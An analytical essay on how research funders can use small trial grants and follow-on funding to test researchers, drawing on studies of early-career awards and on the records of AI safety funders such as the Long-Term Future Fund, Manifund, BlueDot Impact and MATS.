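A strict funder makes the opposite mistake of giving up on strong researchers who fail once. In the invented sequence, 24 of the 80 strong researchers who receive $60,000 fail, and the funder loses all of them if it stops there. Giving a second trial to everyone who failed would find about 17 of the 24, but it would lose $24 million overall because 513 other people would also get one.

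Second trials can be worth their cost if the funder has other evidence about who deserves one. Suppose mentors would recommend 60% of the strong researchers who failed and 25% of the others. About 10% of the people they recommend would be strong, which is above the 7.6% needed to justify a $60,000 grant. Giving second trials only to this group would find about ten more strong researchers and gain about $5 million. The mentors don't have to be very accurate, since they only need to identify people worth testing again.

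### What stopping costs the grantee

A venture capitalist can spread the risk of failure over dozens of companies, but a researcher usually has one income. The Long-Term Future Fund commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what it thought they would earn in industry. The fund wanted people to be able to change careers without a huge sacrifice, but it also wanted to save money and discourage applicants who only wanted the pay. Its managers treated 70% as a starting point and sometimes adjusted it.

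For somebody who could earn $150,000 in industry, 70% is $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. The grant didn't include health insurance or an office. Habryka thought that self-employed people generally needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. Without that addition, $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. If the researcher then waits three months without pay for a decision on renewal, they have earned $52,500 in nine months, or $70,000 a year.

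Some grantees would have earned less at a university, and many value the freedom to choose their own work. But people with children, debts or no savings are more likely to turn such a grant down, so the funder never finds out how good they are. Strong researchers may also be the first to leave, since they tend to have the best alternatives.

Funders can reduce these costs without promising to renew. They can decide about follow-on money two months before a grant ends, so nobody has to wait without pay. They can also pay people for two months after a refusal, to cover a job search. At $105,000 a year, that would cost $17,500 per person, or $9.4 million for the 537 people whom the invented funder drops after the $60,000 grant. The programme would still be $25 million ahead. The real cost could be lower, because people who know they will have this time may be more willing to try research, and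 grantmakers may find it easier to refuse a renewal.

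## What early awards did to scientists' careers

Funders that review their early grants often find that the people they backed did better than the people they turned down. Some or all of the gap may be a selection effect, a difference that existed before the grant, and only this part shows that the funder chose well. The rest is a treatment effect, a difference that the grant caused, for example by training people or giving them a credential.

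Most research that tries to separate the two uses the records of government science agencies, because these agencies keep files on rejected applicants. Their grants are often much larger than the small grants given to newcomers.

### Comparing near misses with near winners

The regression discontinuity design, which Howell used to study energy grants, compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. If an agency ranks 100 proposals and can pay for 20, the 20th and 21st may be only a fraction of a point apart, and another panel might have swapped them. A jump in later results at the line (the discontinuity) is therefore probably the effect of the award.

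Some agencies depart from the order of the scores, so a few people above the line get nothing and a few below it get money. Researchers then compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whoever got the money, and calculate

**effect of an award = jump in later results at the line / jump in the chance of funding at the line**

If 90% of applicants just above the funding line get an award and 10% of those just below it do, crossing the line raises the chance of funding by 80 percentage points. If those above the line then publish an average of 0.8 more papers than those below, an award adds one paper on average (0.8 divided by 0.8).

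The method fails if applicants can push their own scores over the funding line, or if something other than funding also changes at the line. Researchers check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of scores just above the line and by comparing the earlier records of applicants just above and just below it. Even when the method works, it measures the effect only for applicants near the line, and a much stronger applicant might gain more or less from the same award. It also deliberately compares people of similar ability, so it can't show whether the funder is good at choosing people.

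### Dutch grants that led to more grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for Dutch researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The funder awarded the grants strictly by score. Over the next eight years, not counting the Veni itself, narrow winners raised more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

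Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says whoever has will be given more. Despite their head start, winners just above the funding cutoff had no measurable advantage in publications or citations over applicants just below it. They may have won more funding later because the first award impressed reviewers, or because they had more time to write good proposals.

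Some of the gap arose because losers stopped competing. The next step for these researchers was a mid-career grant of up to €800,000.

| | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won one | 10% | 26% |
| Success rate of those who applied | 25% | 44% |

If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won. Giving up would then account for 5 points of the 16-point gap between the groups. It would account for 8 points if the extra applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate of 44%. The lower figure is more plausible, because people who don't apply may know that their chances are poor.

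Most rejected applicants who didn't apply again had not left academia or moved abroad. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came to winning, which costs almost nothing and might persuade some to try again.

The effect seems to be much smaller elsewhere. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of people who won early funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points, and the researchers estimated about a 9% chance that the award had no benefit.

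They also fitted a model to all the applicants, including those far from the line, and estimated that 36% of early winners and 29% of similar losers apply again within five years. Winning early funding did not raise reviewers' scores for later proposals, so nearly all of the advantage came from applying more. However, the researchers couldn't follow people from one funder to another, so they couldn't distinguish a loser who took a good proposal elsewhere from one who gave up. This may exaggerate the effect.

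*Science Utopia?* (2026) describes a simulated research system in which language models play the scientists. All the applicants near the funding cutoff applied again, and those who had narrowly won gained no detectable advantage in later funding. This fits the idea that the Matthew effect arises because rejected applicants stop applying, but the evidence is weak because the sample had only 265 applicants and simulated scientists don't need an income between grants.

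### Near misses who seemed to do better

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found what looks like the opposite of the Matthew effect. They studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which averaged $1.3 million over five years. The 561 near winners and 623 near misses had similar records before the decision. Over the next five years, the near misses received about $270,000 less each from the NIH.

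Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near misses published as many papers as the near winners, and their papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near winners. But narrowly missing a grant also made a scientist about 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the system permanently. If the weaker scientists left, the remaining near misses would have a better average record even if failing had not improved their work.

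Too few people left to explain the whole difference. If the near misses would have matched the near winners' 13.3% had they all stayed, and the extra 12% who left would have written as many papers as everyone else but no highly cited ones, their departure would raise the figure only to about 15%. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the real data by removing near winners who had many papers but few highly cited ones until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better. They concluded that failure had probably improved the people who persisted, perhaps by making them work harder.

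Traag and colleagues object that this check works only if everyone who would persist after losing would also have persisted after winning. They simulate an award that has no effect on citations. In the simulation, 20% of winners reapply regardless of their citations, but only the most-cited 10% of losers do. Removing the less-cited half of the returning winners makes the groups the same size, but the remaining winners are the better half of an ordinary group, while the returning losers are the most-cited tenth of all losers, so failure appears to help.

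The objection fits the real data in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. The paper also found at first that near misses who reapplied had more citations than near winners who reapplied, but the difference disappeared when it counted everyone near the funding line, including people who never applied again. Over ten years, it found no benefit from failure at any of the six funders. A reviewer whose comments accompany the paper points out that even the five-year result seems to come from just one funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

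A funder should therefore not reject applicants for their own good. It should also hesitate to dismiss those who narrowly missed an award, since neither study suggests they were worse scientists than those who narrowly won one.

### What fellowships added

Postdoctoral fellowships are closer in size to the small grants that test newcomers. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for one from the NIH between 1980 and 2000. Winning a fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 20%.

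That return may seem small partly because most of the unsuccessful applicants had other options. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) explain in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that these applicants typically looked for a postdoctoral job on a mentor's grant, a place on a training programme, or foundation funding. The comparison is therefore partly between one research job and another. A fellowship could add little on average and still be very valuable to somebody who had no other way to stay in research.

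Heggeness and colleagues also argue that the near-miss comparison is unsuitable for these fellowships. NIH staff read the applications after reviewers had scored them, and about one in eight funding decisions didn't follow the order of the scores. The researchers instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. They estimate that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and the chance of winning a major independent grant by 2.6 to 4.6 points.

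Matching has a similar weakness, though. If staff passed over a well-scored applicant because of something in the file that isn't in the researchers' data, the matched pairs were not really alike, and the fellowship's estimated effect partly reflects the staff's judgement.

The table compares the simple gap between winners and losers with the estimated effect of the award.

| Study and later result | Winners | Losers | Simple gap | Estimated effect of the award |
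|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traag and colleagues: more funding from the same funder | 26% | 15% | 11 points | About 3 points |
| Heggeness and colleagues: any NIH research grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | 10 points | 4.0 to 6.3 points |
| Heggeness and colleagues: a major independent NIH grant | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8 points | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

In each row, a large part of the gap seems to have existed before the award. This is some evidence that reviewers can recognise people who will do well, but they may have seen little that wasn't already on the CV. In the Dutch data, higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations afterwards, but rank was just as strongly related to their earlier publications and citations. A panel that can recognise a good publication record may be unable to identify promising applicants who don't have one.

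Winners of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council also went on to raise more research income than unsuccessful finalists, but did not publish more or get more citations. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners with 406 unsuccessful finalists, weighting the applicants so that the two groups had similar ages, earlier funding and publication records.

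Women who won awards got more citations than women who lost, but men showed no such benefit. In interviews, women praised the awards' protected time and maternity policies, which could explain the result. Of the 24 women interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during their awards. The estimates for men are imprecise, so the difference between men and women is less certain than the benefit to women.

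The researchers also left out 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. This helps the comparison, because none of the remaining unsuccessful applicants had a similar award. But those 45 may have been among the best applicants the council rejected, and leaving them out could make its awards look more useful than they were.

### Emergency grants to Soviet scientists

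Awards can do far more when scientists have no other funding. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) studied grants that the financier George Soros gave to more than 28,000 scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each grant was $500, about a year's salary at the time. To distribute the money within months, Soros's foundation didn't use reviewers. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in approved journals since 1988.

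This rule made it possible to compare scientists who barely qualified with those who barely missed. For example, a physicist with one paper from 1988 and two from 1992 would have qualified, but not if the first paper had appeared in 1987. In a draft of the study, Ganguli (2011) estimates that a grant added 4.8 papers between 1994 and 2002 for scientists near the line, who would otherwise have published about 3.5. The grant also raised the share still publishing in 1998 to 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50%. The foundation spent roughly $100 for each extra paper.

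The exact figures are uncertain. Many eligible scientists never applied, and the records are incomplete, so the chance of having a grant rose by only 15 percentage points at the eligibility cutoff. Estimating the grant's effect means dividing the difference between scientists on either side of the cutoff by 0.15, which makes any error in that difference almost seven times as large. Ganguli also made a simpler comparison of everyone who narrowly qualified with everyone who narrowly didn't, whether or not they got a grant. Those who qualified published about 20% more papers a year, which she treats as a lower bound on the grant's effect.

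The grants helped most where scientists had the fewest alternatives. They kept people in science outside Moscow, but had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science in Moscow, where scientists had more access to other jobs and funding.

The foundation didn't judge how promising these scientists were, so the gains don't show whether it could identify talent. The scientists also weren't newcomers, having published for an average of 17 years. The result still matters to a funder that wants to test people, because researchers who have to leave the field for lack of money produce no more evidence of their ability.

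### How a funder can confirm its own judgement

If awards lead to more awards, a funder that judges its choices by its grantees' later funding will tend to conclude that it chose well, whether or not it did. Suppose a fund has 200 equally able applicants and picks 100 at random. If its grants have the same effect as the Dutch ones, 26 of the people it funded and 10 of the others will go on to win a larger grant. A manager who compared these figures might conclude that the fund had picked the more able applicants, when the grants themselves had caused the difference.

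The manager would be even more likely to believe it with real applicants, because each success comes with a convincing story. Other funders can strengthen the mistake if they support someone because the first fund did, and the first fund then treats their grants as independent confirmation. This is a problem with judging a grant by how much money the grantee raised later, as Manifund did with Timaeus.

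Hiding earlier awards from later reviewers would help, and Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should do this. It wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people who lose may still stop applying, and their later results then seem to confirm that they weren't worth funding.

### Testing whether a funder can spot talent

A better check starts with the people the funder rejected. It can save every applicant's score and look up all of them a few years later, including those who never applied again. Public records are safer than a survey, since rejected applicants have less reason to reply. The funder can then compare high-scoring rejects with low-scoring ones. Neither group had the grant, so it can't explain why one did better. (The high scorers may have found money elsewhere, so the funder should look for that too.)

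The same approach can show whose judgement to trust. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* compares peer reviewers with the NIH staff who could overrule them, and finds that the reviewers' recommendations better predicted who would become an independent researcher. A small fund can make a similar comparison whenever a manager overrules an outside adviser. The people the manager chose have the advantage of the grant, so if they do no better than the people they replaced, the manager's judgement probably adds little.

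Drawing lots among applicants near the funding cutoff gives a cleaner estimate of what the grant does. Pallais hired her data-entry workers at random for the same reason. But few small funds have enough applicants. A fund would need nearly 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one, from 10% to 26%, and about 2,700 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 18% to 21%. Several funds could pool their results, as the six in Traag's study did.

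Later funding and citations both depend partly on reputation, so it also helps to have outsiders judge the work itself. The funder can collect one recent piece of work from each person, remove the names and acknowledgements, and ask experts to rate it without knowing who won. In a small field, some experts will recognise the authors anyway. Blind ratings also still reflect the extra time and practice that a grant pays for, so they are most useful for comparing people who had the same amount of support.

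None of these studies tests whether the results of a first grant reveal something that the application didn't. They compare people who got an award with people who didn't, but answering this question requires comparing grantees with each other. A funder could rate each grantee before the grant and again at the end, before deciding about follow-on money, and later check which rating better predicts how experts judge the next project. If the second rating is no better, the grants may still have paid for good work or helped the researchers, but they didn't improve the funder's predictions.

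People with good results usually get follow-on money and the others don't, so the money itself could explain why the first group's next projects are better. The funder can control for this by also giving follow-on grants to a few randomly chosen people whose first results were poor. In the earlier example of a $20,000 test, each $200,000 follow-on grant to somebody who failed loses about $68,000 on average, so ten would lose about $680,000. The funder should expect about four strong researchers among ten people who passed and probably none among ten who failed. If the test were useless, the funder should expect about one in each group.

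That is a lot to pay to check a $20,000 test, though a funder that plans to run hundreds of them may find it worthwhile. A cheaper version chooses at random only among people with middling results, where the funder is unsure what to do and loses little by choosing this way. But it shows only whether small differences in the middle matter, and the funder would still have to assume that the worst results came from the weakest researchers.

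## What AI safety funders have learned from small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported McCaslin and Turner, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund puts the total at just under $35 million, or about $42,000 a grant.

When the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure, Caleb Parikh, who led it at the end, explained that few others were making AI safety grants in 2017 but several large funders now do, and that the fund's managers had other work they wanted to do. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers develop deep views of a field, because they spend so little time doing research or building organisations. The fund had mostly relied on people who did that work and made grants on the side.

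Legal risks also came to affect which grants Parikh would consider. Many of the grants Parikh was most excited about created such risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. A grant to an individual is often the only way to test somebody who has no organisation behind them, so a funder that finds such grants difficult to make will learn less about new people.

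Parikh did not want a new team to inherit the fund's name, because its record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". If that is right, donors can learn little from the record about how the next fund will do, and much of what the fund learned was never in its database. When a manager who has read someone's drafts for two years leaves, the fund loses knowledge that a list of grants doesn't show. Manifund notes that the fund's last report explaining its grants covers the period up to March 2024.

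Some of the knowledge will carry over, because Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund and both Parikh and Habryka evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. The managers are also deciding how to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund.

### An outsider's review of 23 grants

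In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere checked what had become of the people the fund supported in November 2018 and April 2019, who had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, himself a grantee, suggested the review. Sempere judged each grant against its stated purpose. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, consulted few other people, and left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

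| Outcome | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did as well as expected or better. If all six unclear grants also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere first assumed that people he couldn't find online had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. The unclear grants were also the largest on average, so a review based on public information was weakest for the larger grants.

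Two published examples show how much judgement went into the ratings. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos on AI safety, which had averaged about 20,000 views each. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he couldn't measure whether the videos produced researchers or donors, which he considered the important question. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, which became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, relying largely on what Matyuhin told him.

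Sempere privately shared the other assessments with some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. He didn't publish them because grantees might find them unfair or stressful, and other people might treat a grantee badly after reading a poor review. Most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and he had checked each case so briefly that he expected to have made mistakes.

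Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better, which is the most relevant finding for a funder interested in testing people. This fits the evidence that good researchers tend to remain good, but it also suggests that the fund could have predicted many of the results from past work. A reader of the private version made a similar point and said that few grantees had come as a surprise.

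Sempere rated projects, but a newcomer's project can be worth funding as a test even if it is more likely to fail. To find out whether the grants worked as tests, someone would have to check what the grantees did in the seven years since. They could compare the six people or groups who did better than expected with the six who disappointed, leaving out anything the fund paid for later. Such a small comparison wouldn't prove much, but it would be more evidence than anyone has now.

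### How often funders went back

If funders use small grants as tests, some grantees should get a second, larger grant after a good result. McCaslin's grants grew this way, and Gooen's second grant was also larger than his first.

Manifund's regranting programme is easier to trace, because it publishes the date, the amount and usually the reasons for each grant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants that 22 regrantors made to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million. Regrantors made 146 grants in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, and a regrantor gave to the same project again in a later month in only four cases.

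| Regrantor | Project | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Joel Becker | AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI | $20,000 in July, $20,000 in October, $32,000 in December |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Three months of work on Inspect, software for testing AI models | $10,000 in August, $10,000 in September |
| Thomas Larsen | Research on how AI systems might coordinate without communicating | $30,000 in June, $10,000 in January |
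| Neel Nanda | Research on AI scams that target older people | $4,000 in June, $1,000 in July |

Only Becker's grants grew. In two of the other cases, the second grant came after a month, which is too soon to learn much from the first. So most of these regrantors don't seem to have been testing people with small sums and then backing the best, at least within one cycle. The list understates repeat funding, since a person can come back with a new project, and another funder may pay for the next stage.

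In April 2026, Becker also gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney. He wrote that his original comment on one of its leaders "continues to stand up well", and that colleagues had heavily influenced his updated view. Few grantmakers publicly compare their first opinion of someone with a later one.

### Timaeus and a claimed 53-fold return

Manifund's best-known grant is the $143,200 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the project that became Timaeus. The project set out to test whether it was worth pursuing developmental interpretability, an approach to understanding neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. Jesse Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund in 2025, thought the approach had proved worth pursuing, but said he had only a shallow understanding of the subject.

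The grant therefore tested an idea much more than it tested Jesse Hoogland, the lead researcher. Evan Hubinger had already mentored Hoogland at MATS, and another of the four regrantors, Ryan Kidd, was running MATS at the time. Both had been able to judge him during the fellowship, so for them the Manifund money was a follow-on grant. Other funders knew less about him, and Hoogland believes the public explanations played a significant role in later funding, which included $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

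Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. Manifund calculates that if the 2023 grants had bought shares, the $143,200 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million that all its regrantors had given away by then.

The 53-fold return measures money raised rather than the value of the work, so it would be the same even if Resolution spent the $160 million and achieved nothing. Unlike shareholders, donors have no shares to sell, so the $7.6 million can't pay for any more grants.

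The calculation also assumes that Manifund's whole share of the value depended on its grants. For Timaeus alone to cover the $5.2 million, at least 68% of the $7.6 million would have to depend on them. But Richardson wrote in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and he valued the grants mainly for letting the team start several months sooner. If the chance of the same outcome without Manifund was better than even, less than $3.8 million of the value depended on its grants, not counting the value of the earlier start.

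Manifund compares its best grant with the cost of the whole programme, which makes hindsight less of a problem. The comparison would hold even if the other 200 projects had achieved nothing. But a single success is not enough to tell whether the regrantors would find another, because an equally good group could easily have had no success of that size.

Manifund describes five other successes, which it chose after asking an AI model to rank all its past grants. They differ a lot as examples of scouting. Apollo Research already had $2 million from other funders when three regrantors gave it $335,000. Becker paid Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, and a year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. But at the time Becker described Long as one of the world's top experts on the subject, so the grant gave him time to work but revealed little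 about his ability.

Neuronpedia was a game when it received its first funding, $2,500 from Manifund. Its developers later turned it into a set of tools for examining the insides of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use these tools, but a funder who judged the grant only against its original plan would have recorded it as a failure.

### Whether a newcomer's first $100,000 beats a professional's last

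Manifund argues for giving budgets to part-time grantmakers partly because "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". This is more plausible than it first sounds, because it compares one person's best ideas with another person's worst. Suppose a professional gives away $10 million a year and gets $2 of value per dollar on average, but only $1.10 per dollar from the last few grants. A researcher who gives away $100,000 and gets $1.50 per dollar is a worse grantmaker on average, but a donor with another $100,000 to give should still choose the researcher.

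The claim depends on the researcher knowing of projects that the professional wouldn't have funded. In the 2025 cycle, four projects each received money from four or five regrantors. Together they received about $712,000, more than a third of the total, with the largest share going to Forethought, which researches AI strategy. Regrantors who agree on a project may well be right about it, but they aren't contributing the separate knowledge that the argument depends on.

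Regrantors can also run out of good ideas quickly. Hobbhahn had meant to fund individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. In December he gave about half of his remaining budget, $25,000, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and noted that this wasn't what he had wanted the money for. He thought Lightcone worth supporting, and he may have had no time to look for more people, but donors hardly need a regrantor to tell them about a well-known organisation.

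The argument also weakens as regrantors get larger budgets, because each regrantor will spend their last $100,000 less well than their first. For 2026, Manifund would like to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. The argument supports the smaller budgets better than the larger ones. The case for the larger budgets is that those regrantors have already made good grants, which needs evidence about how the grants turned out.

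Manifund offers no comparison to support the claim, but it could make one. Its 22 regrantors have given away an average of about $232,000 each, so some have gone well past their first $100,000. Outside experts could rate the results of each regrantor's early and late grants without knowing which were which, and also rate some grants that a professional fund had barely approved.

### From computing credits to bets on people

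BlueDot Impact began its rapid grants to pay for computing. The first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and went mostly to people on its courses who wanted to run experiments or repeat published studies. The staff then noticed that some of the most useful grants had paid for things other than computing. They came to treat the grants as "small, focused bets on talented people", sometimes approached people who hadn't applied, and raised the limit to $10,000. The limit is now $20,000.

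BlueDot reports that it has raised its standards as its judgement improved, but it gives no figures to check this against. It pays each rapid grant as a lump sum, so it can't stop funding a project halfway, but the grants are so small that stopping would save little.

In September 2026, BlueDot Impact took over the programme through which Coefficient Giving had paid for people to study or change careers. The two organisations had assessed applications together since May, and Coefficient Giving had made the final decisions. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* lists 84 grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each.

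BlueDot's grants come closer to a deliberate test than almost anything else in the field. Applicants can ask for money to try an uncertain career path or to build evidence that they can do more advanced work, and they propose milestones and decision points. Grantees report every week on what they produced and what changed their minds, and they meet BlueDot staff to decide whether to continue, narrow or change the plan. BlueDot may also contact them after the grant to improve its later funding decisions. Staff also give advice in the meetings, so a good result will partly reflect their help.

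BlueDot now teaches newcomers, gives some of them a few thousand dollars, and can then pay for a year or more of full-time work. It can watch the same person at each stage, which few funders can do. But a mistaken first impression of someone can affect its later decisions about them, so BlueDot has good reason to ask an outsider to judge the largest grants.

The older programme left little evidence about its results. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes four past recipients, all successful. Cecil Abungu's case looks most like a trial grant followed by further funding. A first grant in 2020 let him move from constitutional law to AI governance and spend a year with two research groups, and a second in late 2021 supported a doctorate at Cambridge. Bryce Cai planned to study technical AI safety, switched to an internship on biological risks, and got a job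 there. He thinks he would have made the move several months later without the grant. These four selected cases don't show how many other recipients left the field, or how many rejected applicants entered it anyway.

### Fellowships as longer tests

A fellowship costs more than most small grants, but somebody watches the researcher work. The table describes three of them.

| Fellowship | Length | Selection | Cost per fellow | What can follow |
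|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants | About $41,000 | An extension of 6 to 12 months |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | References, technical tests and interviews | About $125,000 | A job at Anthropic, or an extension |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | One year | 14 fellows from 240 applications | About $7,600 a year | Another year |

The MATS cost is Kidd's figure for each additional fellow. The Anthropic figure is the sum of about $65,000 in pay and four months of computing at roughly $15,000 a month, excluding mentors' time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 35% more applications than in 2025. The foundation's fellows are doctoral students, so they have no later careers to report yet.

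MATS and the Cooperative AI Foundation each accept fewer than 6% of applicants, and *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by the organisers of another programme, describes rates below 5% as very common. Most people who get in already have strong credentials. Fellowships therefore test people whom other funders might have backed anyway, and someone without a track record may first need a grant of a few thousand dollars to build one.

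MATS has the most useful data. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of its last five rounds of applications, compares what applicants submitted with how mentors later rated them. In three rounds, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in mentors' ratings. A timed coding test predicted who got in. In random pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

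This is the best sign in these records that a trial reveals something an application doesn't. Some of the unexplained difference must have other causes, though. Everyone with a rating had already passed a strict selection, which makes applications look less informative than they are, and the ratings also contain errors. Reviewers separately scored a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme, and those scores were only weakly related to the mentors' ratings, even more weakly in later rounds. If ten weeks were enough to measure ability well, the two sets of scores should agree more closely.

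The mentors' separate ratings rose and fell together so much that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation. If mentors wrote the standard evaluations that MATS has suggested, employers would probably get one general opinion repeated under several headings.

MATS extensions are follow-on funding, but they don't seem to filter people much. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that about 80% of those who apply for one get it. Figures in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* show that people who did an extension published more often than those who didn't.

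| Round | Published, without an extension | Published, with an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62% | 94% |
| 7 | 70% | 80% |
| 8 | 48% | 63% |

The people who stayed had up to an extra year of pay and mentoring, so they would probably have published more even if they were no better. People who didn't expect to do well may also not have applied.

Anthropic is much more selective in deciding whom to hire after the fellowship. In January 2026 it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. It later announced that over 35% had taken a full-time job at Anthropic. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous rounds received offers. Some of the variation may be chance, because Anthropic planned its pilot for only 10 to 15 people, so one extra offer would change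 the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $360,000 on fellowships for each person it recruits. The papers are worth something too, and a bad permanent hire could easily cost more. Most fellows don't join, so the fellowship probably affects whom the company employs. But some fellows may have turned down offers, and Anthropic might have made many of the same decisions after a good interview.

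### What alumni figures leave out

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These are good results, but the programme picked people who were able and wanted to work in the field. "Working in AI safety" can also be a broad category. MATS found earlier that 61% of people on an extension in 2024 were working on AI safety full-time within five months, but only 6% of the group had joined technical safety organisations. A further 33% were doing independent research, which usually depends on another grant, and 17% had found no job.

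In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The better skills are a result of training, and the stronger CV is mostly a credential. Only the reference clearly passes on what somebody learned by watching them work. Alumni with successful careers were probably more likely to reply to the survey.

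Kidd argues that MATS should be compared with what fellows would otherwise have done, such as applying for a grant, moving to a city with many AI safety researchers, and hoping that a mentor answers their emails. He thinks MATS adds a lot to that. He also writes that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient, and that some are experienced AI safety researchers. If so, quite a few of them probably work in the field now, and without knowing how many, nobody can tell how much of the 80% is due to MATS.

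In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic fellowship, makes the same complaint about the whole field. The specialist argues that programmes could run cheap studies of past applicants without slowing down their work, but that none has done so.

Kidd has discussed choosing MATS fellows at random, which he expects would take 6 to 18 months to show results. He supports independent evaluation in principle but doubts that a general evaluator could do it well. The work aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody can observe that risk directly, and measuring papers or jobs instead may be misleading. This is a serious problem for judging whether MATS makes the world safer, but it matters less for judging a test, which only has to predict whether experts will think well of somebody's next project.

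### What funders could learn from their own files

MATS could start with its waiting list. It put about 63 applicants on the list in the summer of 2026, and most of them can't have been much worse than the last people to get offers. MATS could look up both groups in two years. Two such rounds would give it more than 120 waitlisted applicants, enough to detect a large effect like the one in the Dutch grants, but not a small one.

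A funder can check the ratings it already has by getting blind ratings of recent work by fellows who finished at least two years ago. It can then see whether the application rating or the mentor's rating better predicted the blind ratings. It should not compare fellows who had an extension with those who did not.

Anthropic hires some people after watching them for four months as fellows and others after interviews, so unlike a charity, it can compare how well the two groups do in their jobs. If former fellows do no better than similar people hired the usual way, the company is paying too much for the fellowship as a hiring test, though the fellowship may still train people and produce good papers.

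BlueDot has made 1,362 rapid grants, enough to estimate a success rate of 16% to within about 2 percentage points. It receives grantees' reports and knows which of them later applied for a larger grant. Before the results arrive, it could record how good it expects each grantee and each rejected applicant to be. Most of the grants date from 2026, so it will have to wait a year or two to see how the grantees' careers develop.

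Manifund applicants post their proposals publicly, so outsiders could study the program without asking for access. They could track applicants who raised nothing as well as those who got grants, and read what regrantors thought before the results were known.

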